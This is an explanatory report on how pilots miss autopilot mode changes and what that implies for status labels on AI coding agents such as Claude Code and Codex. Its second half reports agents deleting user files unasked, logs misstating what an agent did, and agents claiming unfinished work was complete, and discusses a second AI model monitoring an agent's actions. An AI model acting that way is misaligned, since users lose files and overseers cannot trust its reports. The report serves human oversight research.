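Six of the 12 crews strayed from the assigned path by more than the study's limits of 20 degrees of heading or 200 feet of altitude. In five of them, the pilot monitoring failed to detect the deviation. Two of these five pilots were looking at the panel, one for more than 12 seconds and the other for 15. The other three were managing the flaps. The pilot monitoring in the sixth crew announced the deviation, but that crew still had the largest altitude error, 1,400 feet.

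Four of the six pilots flying whose aircraft strayed had not checked what the pilot monitoring entered. One pilot monitoring announced the correct heading of 340 degrees but dialled in 240, so the callout did not reveal the error. The pilot flying spent 11 seconds concentrating on the flight director, which was giving guidance towards the wrong heading, and the aircraft ended up 40 degrees off course.

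Dehais and colleagues also measured how long each instrument went without either pilot looking at it. The longest gaps were typically about 12 seconds for airspeed and 14 seconds for altitude. Compared with Jarvis's totals, these gaps are more direct evidence that two pilots can neglect the same instrument at once. But the gaps were not significantly longer in the crews that strayed, so they do not explain why those crews did worse.

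The study measured whether pilots caught deviations from the flight path, not mode changes, and it did not analyse looks at the FMA. The task was also deliberately hard. In an accompanying survey, medium-haul crews reported about one go-around a year, and long-haul crews one every five to ten years. Still, if the pilot monitoring can miss a 600-foot altitude error while entering data, a change of a few letters on the FMA would be at least as easy to miss.

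### Which changes to call out

At the 43 mode changes an hour in Björklund's study, pilots who called out and confirmed every change would speak once every 42 seconds on average, and much more often during a busy climb or approach.

In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-3* (2016), an advisory committee on airline training found that airlines' procedures for announcing mode changes varied widely. Boeing and Airbus both recommend announcing the changes but let airlines write their own procedures. Some airlines had tried requiring a spoken exchange for every change. Their crews found this a burden and missed callouts or deliberately left them out when busy, particularly near airports. Observers on airline flights reported the same thing, and some crews had developed methods that did not follow company procedure. These reports support Goteman and Dekker's finding, but the committee does not give compliance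 rates.

The committee describes three other methods. A pilot can point at the new label, which works even if the other pilot is talking to a controller. Each pilot can check the label silently, which keeps the cockpit quiet, but neither the other pilot nor an examiner can tell whether they checked. An airline can also combine methods, using callouts for unexpected changes and for critical manoeuvres such as go-arounds, and silent checks or pointing for the rest.

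The committee thought a combination might work best, and gave an example for an Airbus at an imaginary airline. If the pilot flying starts a descent in open descent mode, which the airline treats as standard, nobody has to announce the mode. If the pilot flying chooses any other vertical mode, they call it out, and the pilot monitoring checks the FMA and the flight path. The pilots always call out altitude capture because the airline considers it critical, but they both check the subsequent change to altitude hold silently.

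Calling out only unexpected changes would reduce the number of callouts and might make the remaining ones more meaningful. But a pilot has to notice an unexpected change before calling it out. If every change requires a callout, silence suggests that the crew missed one, whereas with selective callouts it could also mean that the change was routine. The committee mentions trials in which calling out every change improved crews' awareness, but it does not identify the trials or report a comparison with selective callouts.

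The committee thought it was more important for pilots to understand a mode's consequences than to announce the mode. It wanted the FAA to include its advice in guidance for airlines. The relevant document at the time was a 2003 circular, AC 120-71A. The FAA replaced it in January 2017 with AC 120-71B, which also covers pilot monitoring duties. In November 2022, the FAA added AC 120-123, a circular on managing the flight path.

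The committee quotes the UK regulator's suggestion that pilots watch their instruments with the autopilot on just as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis argues that this is unrealistic. With the autopilot on, the attitude display rarely shows anything that needs action, so pilots gradually learn to look elsewhere, and overriding that habit would take constant conscious effort. The same argument applies to the FMA, where most looks also reveal nothing new.

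## Does training help?

With training, the 747-400 pilots might have known what VNAV ALT meant, and an airline can train its pilots without changing its aircraft. In work for Boeing in 2000, Mumaw similarly argued that better training was the short-term option because new interfaces would take a long time to arrive.

Some courses teach how the modes work, so that pilots can interpret a label and predict the next one. Others teach pilots how to monitor, including what to check and when to speak up. Pilots generally did better on tests soon after either kind of course. But most tests measured something close to mode awareness rather than mode awareness itself, and they took place in simulators, in classrooms or online, not on airline flights.

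### Why, when and how

Boeing drew on surveys, simulator studies, incident reports and cockpit jumpseat observations. Mumaw reported that pilots generally used basic features well but relied on a limited set of procedures and lacked the understanding of the system needed to reason about unfamiliar behaviour. They had trouble assessing what the automation was doing, choosing a mode for the situation, and recognising the system's traps.

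Courses for pilots new to glass cockpits concentrated on how to carry out tasks and said little about why a mode exists or when to use it. They were weak even on how to manage the vertical path. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. Mumaw thought this was difficult because the cockpit gives little feedback about the system's internal state, there is usually no teacher present, and complicated logic can look inconsistent.

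Boeing's answer was a reference document for the 757 and 767 with three linked levels:

- Tasks, such as an early descent, with the pilot's choices and the likely traps.
- Modes, such as flight level change, with the reason each one exists, how it works, when to use it and how it can catch a pilot out.
- Concepts, such as VNAV's descent path, which explain the behaviour of several modes at once.

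Mumaw suggested teaching this material with a desktop simulator. The pilot would get a realistic task, choose a mode, set it up with help, and then discuss the wider lesson. Boeing was supplying material for airlines' own courses and had not yet tested whether it improved performance. Flight level change was a good example, since the crew of Asiana 214 misunderstood the 777's version of it thirteen years later.

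### Eighteen hours in a classroom

Casner (2003), in *Teaching Cockpit Automation in the Classroom*, tested whether pilots could learn cockpit automation without a simulator. Eight flight instructors who flew small piston-engine aircraft took 18 hours of classes on the automation of a large jet. They had a textbook and an overhead projector but no equipment to practise on. The course covered which buttons to press, how each function works, and what the aircraft would do if nobody touched anything.

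The pilots averaged 91% on a multiple-choice exam. Each then flew a practice leg and a test leg between San Francisco and Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator. If the experimenter had to help with a task, even by a gesture, the pilot scored zero for it. The pilots completed 76% of the procedures unaided and answered 89% of the questions correctly. They scored 96% on questions about modes and targets and 81% on questions about what the aircraft would do with no further input.

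These scores are impressive for people new to airliners. But Casner had no comparison group and did not test the pilots beforehand, so we can't tell how much they could have worked out from the displays alone. Casner also does not say how long after the classes the test took place.

The 96% also measures prompted knowledge, since a question such as "What roll mode is engaged?" directs the pilot's attention to the flight mode annunciator (FMA).

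A companion study, Casner's *Learning About Cockpit Automation* (2003), did have a comparison group. Eight pilots studied a textbook on automation and practised over five flights in a small aircraft with an autopilot and a GPS navigation computer. These pilots and eight untrained pilots then tried to operate a computer simulation of a jet's automation without being taught how to use it. The trained pilots completed 77% of the tasks and the untrained pilots 54%.

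The untrained pilots did well mainly on tasks where a button's label indicated what to do. The trained pilots succeeded at intercepting a course 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the untrained pilots. That task involves the difference between armed and active modes.

Casner attributes the trained pilots' success to general principles they carried over from one machine to the other. This is plausible because the controls looked quite different, but the untrained pilots had done neither the reading nor the flying. A third group that practised the procedures without the explanations would have shown how much the principles added. In addition, most of the tasks required pilots to operate the system rather than notice what it had done by itself.

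### A tutor built from the autopilot's software

A computer tutor can give pilots more practice at reading the labels. *The VNAV Tutor* (Chappell, Crowther and colleagues, 1997) describes one aimed at mode awareness. *Autopilot Tutor* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues) describes a web-based tutor for the autopilot's other modes, with rules taken from the autopilot software.

The tutor shows a working mode control panel and primary flight display, and gives the pilot instructions from air traffic control. In one drill, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and the controller clears it to 6,000. The pilot has to choose the right action on the panel, predict the new FMA labels, and identify what the autopilot is now set to do.

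At first, the tutor adds information that a real cockpit lacks. It shows on the altitude scale where capture will begin, and labels each control with what it would do at that moment. The vertical speed wheel, for example, normally sets a rate of climb or descent towards the selected altitude. Turning it during capture cancels the capture, and the aircraft flies away from that altitude. The FMA can show the same words in both cases, so the pilot has to learn to combine them with other information on the display. The tutor removes its hints as the pilot improves.

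The tutor addresses the problem of overloaded labels more directly than Casner's courses did, but Sherry and colleagues report no measured gains. They planned to compare pilots who used the tutor with pilots who studied ordinary flight manuals. The earlier MD-11 experiment is a reason for caution, because its two-hour course alone made no statistically significant difference.

### Teaching pilots to ask questions

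Telling pilots to watch the FMA more closely is unlikely to work for long. In *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) argued that nobody can maintain complete awareness throughout a duty period. They described monitoring as seeking information to make sense of the situation, rather than staring at a display and waiting for something to happen.

In the training method that followed from this idea, pilots repeatedly decide what most needs checking, look for the relevant information, compare it with what they expected, and decide whether to act. In the climb to 14,000 feet, a pilot might ask whether the aircraft will level off in time, check the mode and selected altitude, and speak up if either is wrong. Billman, Baron and Mumaw (2023), in *Cognitive Engineering in Training*, identified monitoring skills that pilots learn from experience but not from training,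 so newer pilots may have the most to gain.

### An experiment with an unhelpful captain

Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, tested a one-hour course based on this cycle. Nineteen first officers from a major US airline, most in their first five years there, acted as pilot monitoring in a 737-700 simulator. They did not know that the captain beside them belonged to the research team. The captain followed a script, left problems for the first officer to raise, and made deliberate mistakes.

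Each first officer flew two descents before the course and two after it. Ten of them started with arrivals at Washington Dulles and nine with arrivals at Las Vegas, and then they switched. The four scenarios contained 15 challenges, such as a wrong altimeter setting, a false descent path, and a request to extend the flaps at too high a speed. Six of the 15 involved an inappropriate mode.

One of these six used the altitude-knob trap from the earlier climb example. The captain dialled in a lower altitude during capture, and the system switched to vertical speed mode, which would not properly manage the next altitude restriction. The first officers handled this successfully in 14 of the 18 cases the researchers could score.

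The first officers did much worse on another mode problem. A controller had cleared the aircraft to 11,000 feet, but the captain left it in VNAV, which would level it off at 14,000 because of a limit in the stored plan. Only five of the 16 first officers dealt with this in time. Both counts combine flights from before and after the course.

During the course, the first officers worked through slides with a trainer and discussed the flights they had just made. They also watched a video of another pilot monitoring part of the same route, then described what that pilot should have checked, where to find it and what to do about it. The trainer stressed the importance of telling the other pilot about problems. The course did not teach the logic of the modes.

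The researchers scored each response from 1 (bad) to 4 (ideal) and counted a 3 or 4 as a success. The average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). Successes rose from 80 to 103, out of roughly 140 planned challenges in each session. Thirteen of the 19 pilots improved and five got worse. As a group, the pilots were no faster at resolving the problems they dealt with successfully.

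The table shows the average scores for the two groups.

| Group | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Dulles first, then Las Vegas | 2.51 | 3.19 |
| Las Vegas first, then Dulles | 3.17 | 3.28 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the pilots who started with Dulles, where the challenges were harder. Averaging the two groups' gains removes the effect of difficulty, because each airport came first for one group and second for the other:

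(0.68 + 0.11) / 2 ≈ 0.40

So the difference in difficulty does not explain the overall gain. But the result depends heavily on one low average, while the other three are close to 3.2. Perhaps the course helps mainly with hard problems, or those ten pilots were slow to settle in. The researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the groups' gains, but with so few pilots they could easily have missed one.

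A more serious weakness is that no group flew both sessions without taking the course. Flying two descents full of problems is good practice in itself. By the second session, the pilots also knew that the study was about monitoring, and they may have learned to watch the captain more carefully because the same captain had already made several mistakes. Billman and colleagues acknowledge that practice or the familiar captain could explain the gain. They also tested the pilots immediately after the course, so the study did not measure how long any benefit lasts.

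The scores are useful because they depend on what pilots said and did rather than where they looked. However, the researchers did not analyse the six mode challenges separately. In five, the captain had chosen the wrong mode or failed to change it. Only the sixth, a switch to vertical speed, was a mode change that nobody had selected, so the experiment is much better evidence about catching a colleague's mistakes than about noticing automatic changes.

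### The flight director and the pilots' eyes

The airline's instructors suspected that the flight director's guidance bars held the pilot monitoring's attention on the primary flight display. The researchers therefore turned the bars off on the first officer's side for half of the flights. On final approach, the first officers looked at that display 41% of the time with the bars on and 49% with them off, the opposite of what the instructors expected. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

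Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, suggest that pilots may have needed longer to work out what the aircraft was doing without the flight director bars. The bars made no difference to the challenge scores, which averaged 3.02 with them and 3.05 without. But this was a weak test because none of the challenges took place on final approach, where the instructors thought the bars mattered.

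The eye tracker recorded the whole primary flight display as one area, so it could not show whether the course led pilots to look at the FMA more often. Zaal and colleagues instead examined four challenges about altitude restrictions and flap speeds. Successful pilots seemed to look more at the display with the information they needed, while unsuccessful pilots divided their attention in much the same way in each challenge.

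This comparison is only suggestive. Some unsuccessful groups had as few as four pilots. In one flap challenge, the pilots who failed moved the lever almost as soon as the captain asked, so their viewing percentages come from very short recordings. An initial check found no difference in where pilots looked before and after the course.

These results are relevant to gaze-based training, in which instructors use eye-tracking recordings to improve how pilots scan their displays. Airlines are interested in it, and more new simulators come with eye trackers. But Zaal and colleagues question whether there is a fixed scanning pattern for instructors to identify and teach, since the successful pilots seemed to adapt their scanning to the problem.

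A simple habit might still be worth teaching for mode changes, such as looking at the FMA after pressing a mode button. The 747-400 pilots often failed to do this. An instructor would also have to ask pilots what they had read there and what the aircraft would do next.

### Two trials from 2025

*A Training Study to Improve Monitoring During A Go-Around* (Mumaw, Villa and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison group that the 2021 experiment lacked. Sixteen 737 first officers acted as pilot monitoring in eight simulated go-arounds, took a training module, and then monitored eight more. The pilot flying, who was working with the researchers, flew half the go-arounds badly.

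Eight of the first officers received training similar to what airlines use now, which focuses on callouts and required actions. The other eight learned how the aircraft and autoflight system would behave at each stage, which indications mattered most, and what values should prompt them to act. On the badly flown go-arounds, this second group did significantly better on five measures. For example, they were better at calling out problems with the flying, and the captain's poor flying lasted less time.

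Both groups had the same amount of simulator practice, so practice alone cannot explain the difference. This makes the study stronger evidence for training than the 2021 experiment, even with only eight pilots in each group. The result also suggests that pilots monitor better when they know what to expect, as Sarter and Woods argued. But the new module taught both system behaviour and monitoring, so the result does not show which helped. The study measured airspeed control, knowledge of go-arounds and how well the pilot flying performed the manoeuvre, but not whether the first officers noticed mode changes.

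Airlines would find a web course easier to adopt. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation* (2025), Billman, Corry and colleagues tested an online tutorial on monitoring a descent. Thirty-eight airline pilots took a multiple-choice test before the tutorial and another version two days after. Their average score rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, and all but one improved.

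The tutorial clearly taught the pilots something, but part of the gain in their scores probably came from learning vocabulary. Scores rose by 34 percentage points on the tutorial's own core concepts, compared with 21 points on managing the aircraft's height and speed, which pilots already knew more about. The study again had no comparison group. The gain is not evidence of better mode awareness, because the scores exclude the test's only pair of questions on automation, which the researchers included as an exploratory control. They hope to run a simulator study to test whether the tutorial changes how pilots perform.

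### Keeping what a course teaches

Two days is a short time to remember something a pilot may not need for months. Sherry and colleagues expected pilots' knowledge of rarely used autopilot behaviour to weaken, and suggested using the tutor during recurrent training or on layovers. Ordinary flying may not refresh this knowledge, for the reasons Mumaw gave. If VNAV behaves as expected on a hundred flights, the pilot gets no practice with unexpected behaviour.

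An airline could test this during its regular simulator checks. It would give the course to a randomly chosen half of its pilots and, several months later, present every pilot with an unannounced mode change shown only on the FMA. This would measure mode awareness and how long the training's effect lasts. But pilots expect problems in a simulator check, so the airline would still need to observe ordinary flights to learn whether the habit had carried over.

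## What does this imply for status displays on AI systems?

AI agents also have modes. A coding agent, for example, can read and change a project's files and run commands. A short label on the screen shows whether it is only planning, will ask before it acts, or will act without asking. Progress lines and an activity log show what it is doing and what it has done.

The aviation studies give good reason to suspect that users miss or misread mode labels on AI systems, but pilots' miss rates do not apply to people using software at a desk. No published study appears to have changed an agent's mode label without warning and measured whether users noticed. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people follow an agent's progress, check its work and answer its requests for permission.

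### Two displays

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows its current mode in a status bar when used in a terminal, a window for typed commands. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *permission modes* lists six labels.

| Label | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| manual mode on | Asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network |
| accept edits on | Edits files in the working folder, and runs common file commands there, without asking |
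| plan mode on | Explores and proposes changes, and normally cannot edit until the user approves the plan |
| auto mode on | Acts without routine requests, while a second AI model reviews its actions |
| don't ask on | Does only what needs no approval or has it already, and refuses the rest |
| bypass permissions on | Acts immediately, with a few exceptions |

Users step through the modes by pressing Shift+Tab, but the mode can also change in other ways. When a user approves a plan, the session switches from plan mode to the mode named in the chosen answer. In auto mode, the reviewing model may block an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. If an administrator disables auto mode for a whole organisation, a running session leaves it and displays a message.

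OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a shorter list. In mid-2026, OpenAI described a selector in the Codex app with three choices: Default permissions, Full access and Custom. In the terminal, users type a command to switch.

These choices combine several settings. One limits which files and network connections the agent can reach, and another determines when it stops for approval. OpenAI explains that a third determines whether the user or a separate reviewing agent answers those approval requests. "Custom" stands for whatever combination the user saved in a settings file, perhaps months earlier, so a user cannot tell from the label alone whether the agent will ask before acting.

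### Do users know what the agent is doing?

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether people know an agent's state. Its 14 participants designed prototypes of agents that operate websites, then watched them run. Many lost track of whether an agent was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them. The paper lists seven who did. But the study examined what designers need from their tools, so it does not provide a miss rate for ordinary users.

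Divided attention may partly explain why people miss changes on a display. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) supervised agents on a screen split between the agent's written plan and its live actions. Eight described switching between the two and often missing actions because the display changed so quickly.

Other users may not be watching. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who were using GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar program. By their group averages, the developers spent about 19% of the session watching the agent run. This is far more than the roughly 2% that pilots spend looking at the flight mode annunciator (FMA), but it covers everything the agent displayed, not just its mode. The researchers also had no eye tracker, so they could not tell whether someone was looking at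 an open window.

One of these developers produced code that passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored zero for understanding it and admitted to not having really looked at any files. A successful result is therefore poor evidence that the user knew what the agent was doing.

### Do users read the logs?

A log helps only if people read it and it is correct. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. The 12 participants found this long-winded and missed small errors that mattered. One asked for a pizza and two side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

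The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the original display. This is a reason for caution about displays that explain an agent's behaviour. The same caution applies to the aviation displays that pilots liked, because nobody had tested whether they helped pilots catch wrong modes.

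Many people may not keep or check a log. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 20% reported logging or auditing the agent's actions, although 57% said they watched its output and stepped in when needed.

### Do users check before approving?

A request for permission is harder to miss than a status label because the agent waits for an answer. Yet 64% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same, so developers who were careful about code were not reliably careful about actions. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

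*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's direct test of this behaviour, in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

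Anthropic was arguing for a mode with fewer requests. The testers' own files were not at risk, so some may have approved a command they would have refused outside the test. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the timing at random, so the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits the common worry about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they receive so many.

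The experiment measured only what testers did. A tester who approved the command may not have read it, may have read it without seeing the danger, or may have decided that nothing in a test environment mattered. Each possibility needs a different remedy, as it does for pilots.

The wording of an approval request can be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the request had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80, some of which were also among the 31, the user had set the agent to act without asking. Like aviation incident reports, these can't be used to estimate how often approvals lead to harm.

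People without programming experience also approve unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a simulated agent tried to do things beyond what the user had requested. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of the agent's work and explicitly approved most of these actions.

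### What may carry over from aviation

Designers cannot assume that users have noticed a system's state just because the screen shows it. People using AI agents have at least as much competing for their attention as pilots do, and many leave the agent running while they do something else. The studies above make it plausible that these users also miss mode labels, but they do not show how often.

The aviation studies also suggest that users are most likely to miss changes they did not ask for. The evidence for this is modest, and the 747-400 pilots also often failed to check changes they had made themselves. Designers should therefore test whether users notice both kinds of change.

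The direction of a mode change may matter more for an agent. If Claude Code leaves auto mode and goes back to asking for permission, the user finds out when the next request appears. If it resumes auto mode, the requests stop, and a user who has just approved one action and might expect to be asked about the next would have to notice that no request came. Pilots in the 737 experiment were slow to notice indications that had disappeared, so a change from asking to acting without asking should probably have the stronger signal.

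A mode can also change between sessions. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, with a notice for users who had not chosen a default. Someone who missed the notice might still have expected the agent to ask before acting.

Users can also read a label correctly and misunderstand its consequences. Several of Claude Code's labels could cause this:

- "Accept edits on" also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking.
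- "Don't ask on" sounds like permission to act freely, but the agent refuses anything that would have needed a new approval.
- "Plan mode on" covers different rules for running commands. Depending on the session, the user approves them, the second model reviews them, or they run with almost no check. In sessions where the user has made bypass mode available, the software does not block edits either.

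The third example resembles VNAV, where one label stands for several behaviours. Shift+Tab in Claude Code is similar to the altitude knob, which has a different effect during capture. In plan mode, Shift+Tab normally switches to another mode, but if the agent is waiting for approval of its plan, the same keys approve it. Nobody appears to have measured how often users make any of these mistakes.

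Similar labels can also mean different things in different products. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends Codex's read-only mode for planning without making changes. In that mode the agent cannot run commands without approval, but in Claude Code's plan mode it often can. An airline pilot usually flies one type of aircraft at a time, whereas 91% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey used at least two coding agents.

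### What differs

Pilots study a finite set of modes, and examiners test them on it. A person can start using an agent within minutes, without training, and the developer can add a mode or change a default a month later. An agent's display therefore has to work for someone who has never read the manual, so plain labels probably matter more there than in a cockpit.

On the other hand, a user who understood the labels perfectly still could not predict what an agent will do. A pilot who knows how flight level change mode works can predict how the aircraft will respond, but an agent's label mainly shows what the agent may do without asking. The agent still chooses its own steps, and in auto mode a second model evaluates many of them.

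Some limits on an agent do not appear in the label. For example, a user in auto mode might type "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send its changes to the project's shared copy. The reviewing model treats this as a reason to block a push, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. Anthropic warns that this can remove the instruction, and recommends setting a fixed rule if the user needs a guarantee. If the instruction is lost, the label still reads "auto mode on", so even a user who checks it every few seconds will see no change.

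Users may also get fewer clues from an agent's behaviour than pilots get from an aircraft's. Pilots can hear the engines or feel the nose move, but an agent can delete a file without any sound or movement. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to clean up a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing, until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

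An agent has a great advantage over an autopilot because it can explain itself in words. For example, it could say that it is about to delete 14 files and that the current mode does not require approval. It can write an explanation for any situation, not just the few common ones covered by the displays that aviation researchers spent years designing.

The explanation may be wrong, though. The log listed three items instead of two, and 41% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they often saw agents report that work was complete when parts were missing or broken. Designers should therefore take the status label from the software that enforces the permissions and use the agent's own account only as a supplement.

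An agent can also stop and wait, unlike an aircraft in flight. This removes the time pressure that made several of the aviation cases dangerous, but the user still has to think before answering. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most permission requests are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

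Users who approve fewer actions individually can be just as attentive. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approval but also interrupted it more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble, in which case they depend more on the status display than beginners do.

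Developers can also have a second model check the agent's actions, somewhat as a second pilot checks the first. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Of the 116 it allowed, the testers refused only six. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16:

116 × 0.136 ≈ 16

So in this test, a person added little to the automatic check when the commands were obviously dangerous. A person might add more when the danger depends on something only they know, such as which folder holds the family photos.

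### Testing a status indicator

A developer could test whether users notice a label by changing it during ordinary work. Suppose 20 regular users of an agent join what they believe is a study of coding. The experimenters give each user a copy of a project and explain that the agent must not delete anything from one folder without the user's approval. The agent starts in ask-first mode.

Partway through, the experimenters switch the agent to act-without-asking mode. The label changes as it would in normal use, and nobody mentions it. This change is real and has consequences, unlike the false labels in the 747-400 study. Two minutes later, the agent begins a step that will delete files from the protected folder.

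The experimenters score four things separately:

- **Looking:** did the user's eyes land on the label after the change and before the deletion?
- **Noticing:** did the user mention the change at the time, or describe it correctly afterwards?
- **Understanding:** when asked afterwards, could the user explain what the agent was allowed to do in the new mode?
- **Acting:** did the user switch the mode back or stop the agent before it deleted anything?

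The experimenters have to wait until the task is over to ask the questions, so as not to draw attention to the label. Some users will say they noticed a change when they are only guessing. To estimate how many, the experimenters could give a second group the same task and questions without changing the mode.

The eye tracker in Schwerd and Schulte's cockpit had an average error of about one degree, or about 1 centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. A line of text in a terminal is often only half that height, so experimenters using eye tracking might need to enlarge the status label or leave space around it.

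The table shows an invented result.

| Measure | Users who succeeded | Users lost since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | 14 | 6 |
| Noticing | 12 | 2 |
| Understanding | 7 | 5 |
| Acting | 5 | 2 |

In this example, everyone who noticed the change had also looked at the label. In a real test, some users might notice the change in peripheral vision or from the agent's behaviour, which is another reason to score the measures separately.

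Only a quarter of these users protected the folder. A brighter label would mainly help the eight who did not notice the change, while the five who noticed it but did not understand it need clearer wording. The last two knew what the new mode allowed and still did nothing, so the experimenters would have to ask them why.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used a similar breakdown in *Looks Fine to Me* to study how people check an agent's code. Thirty-six participants received 71 pieces of code, each with a hidden defect that the supplied tests did not catch. In 65 cases the participant did some extra checking, in 40 the checks addressed a relevant risk, in 35 they produced evidence of the defect, and in 30 the participant recognised it. Participants fixed 28 of the defects, two of them by a less direct route. When they missed a defect, they usually rated their confidence in the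 solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experimenters in a label test should therefore not substitute confidence for the four scores.

### How much 20 users can show

Eight of the 20 users in the example did not notice the change, which is a miss rate of 40%. With so few people, the true rate could be quite different. If *p* is the true chance that a user misses the change, the chance of exactly *k* misses among 20 users is:

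P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* users from 20. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of *p* at which eight or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value at which eight or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

P(8 or more misses) = 0.025 when *p* ≈ 0.19

P(8 or fewer misses) = 0.025 when *p* ≈ 0.64

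The interval therefore runs from about 19% to 64%. The developer would know that misses are common, but not whether they affect one user in five or nearly two in three. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side of 40% would take roughly 92 users.

Comparing two labels is even harder. If another 20 users tried a brighter label and only four missed the change, the miss rate would have halved, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if both labels were equally noticeable.

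Testing each user several times would provide more data, but the later trials would be less realistic. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. Users who discover one planted mode change will probably start watching for others, so the first change gives the best estimate of ordinary behaviour. Experimenters should also vary the timing of that change. If users pay less attention as a session goes on, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment seemed to, a test that always changes the label in the first ten minutes would overstate how well the display works.
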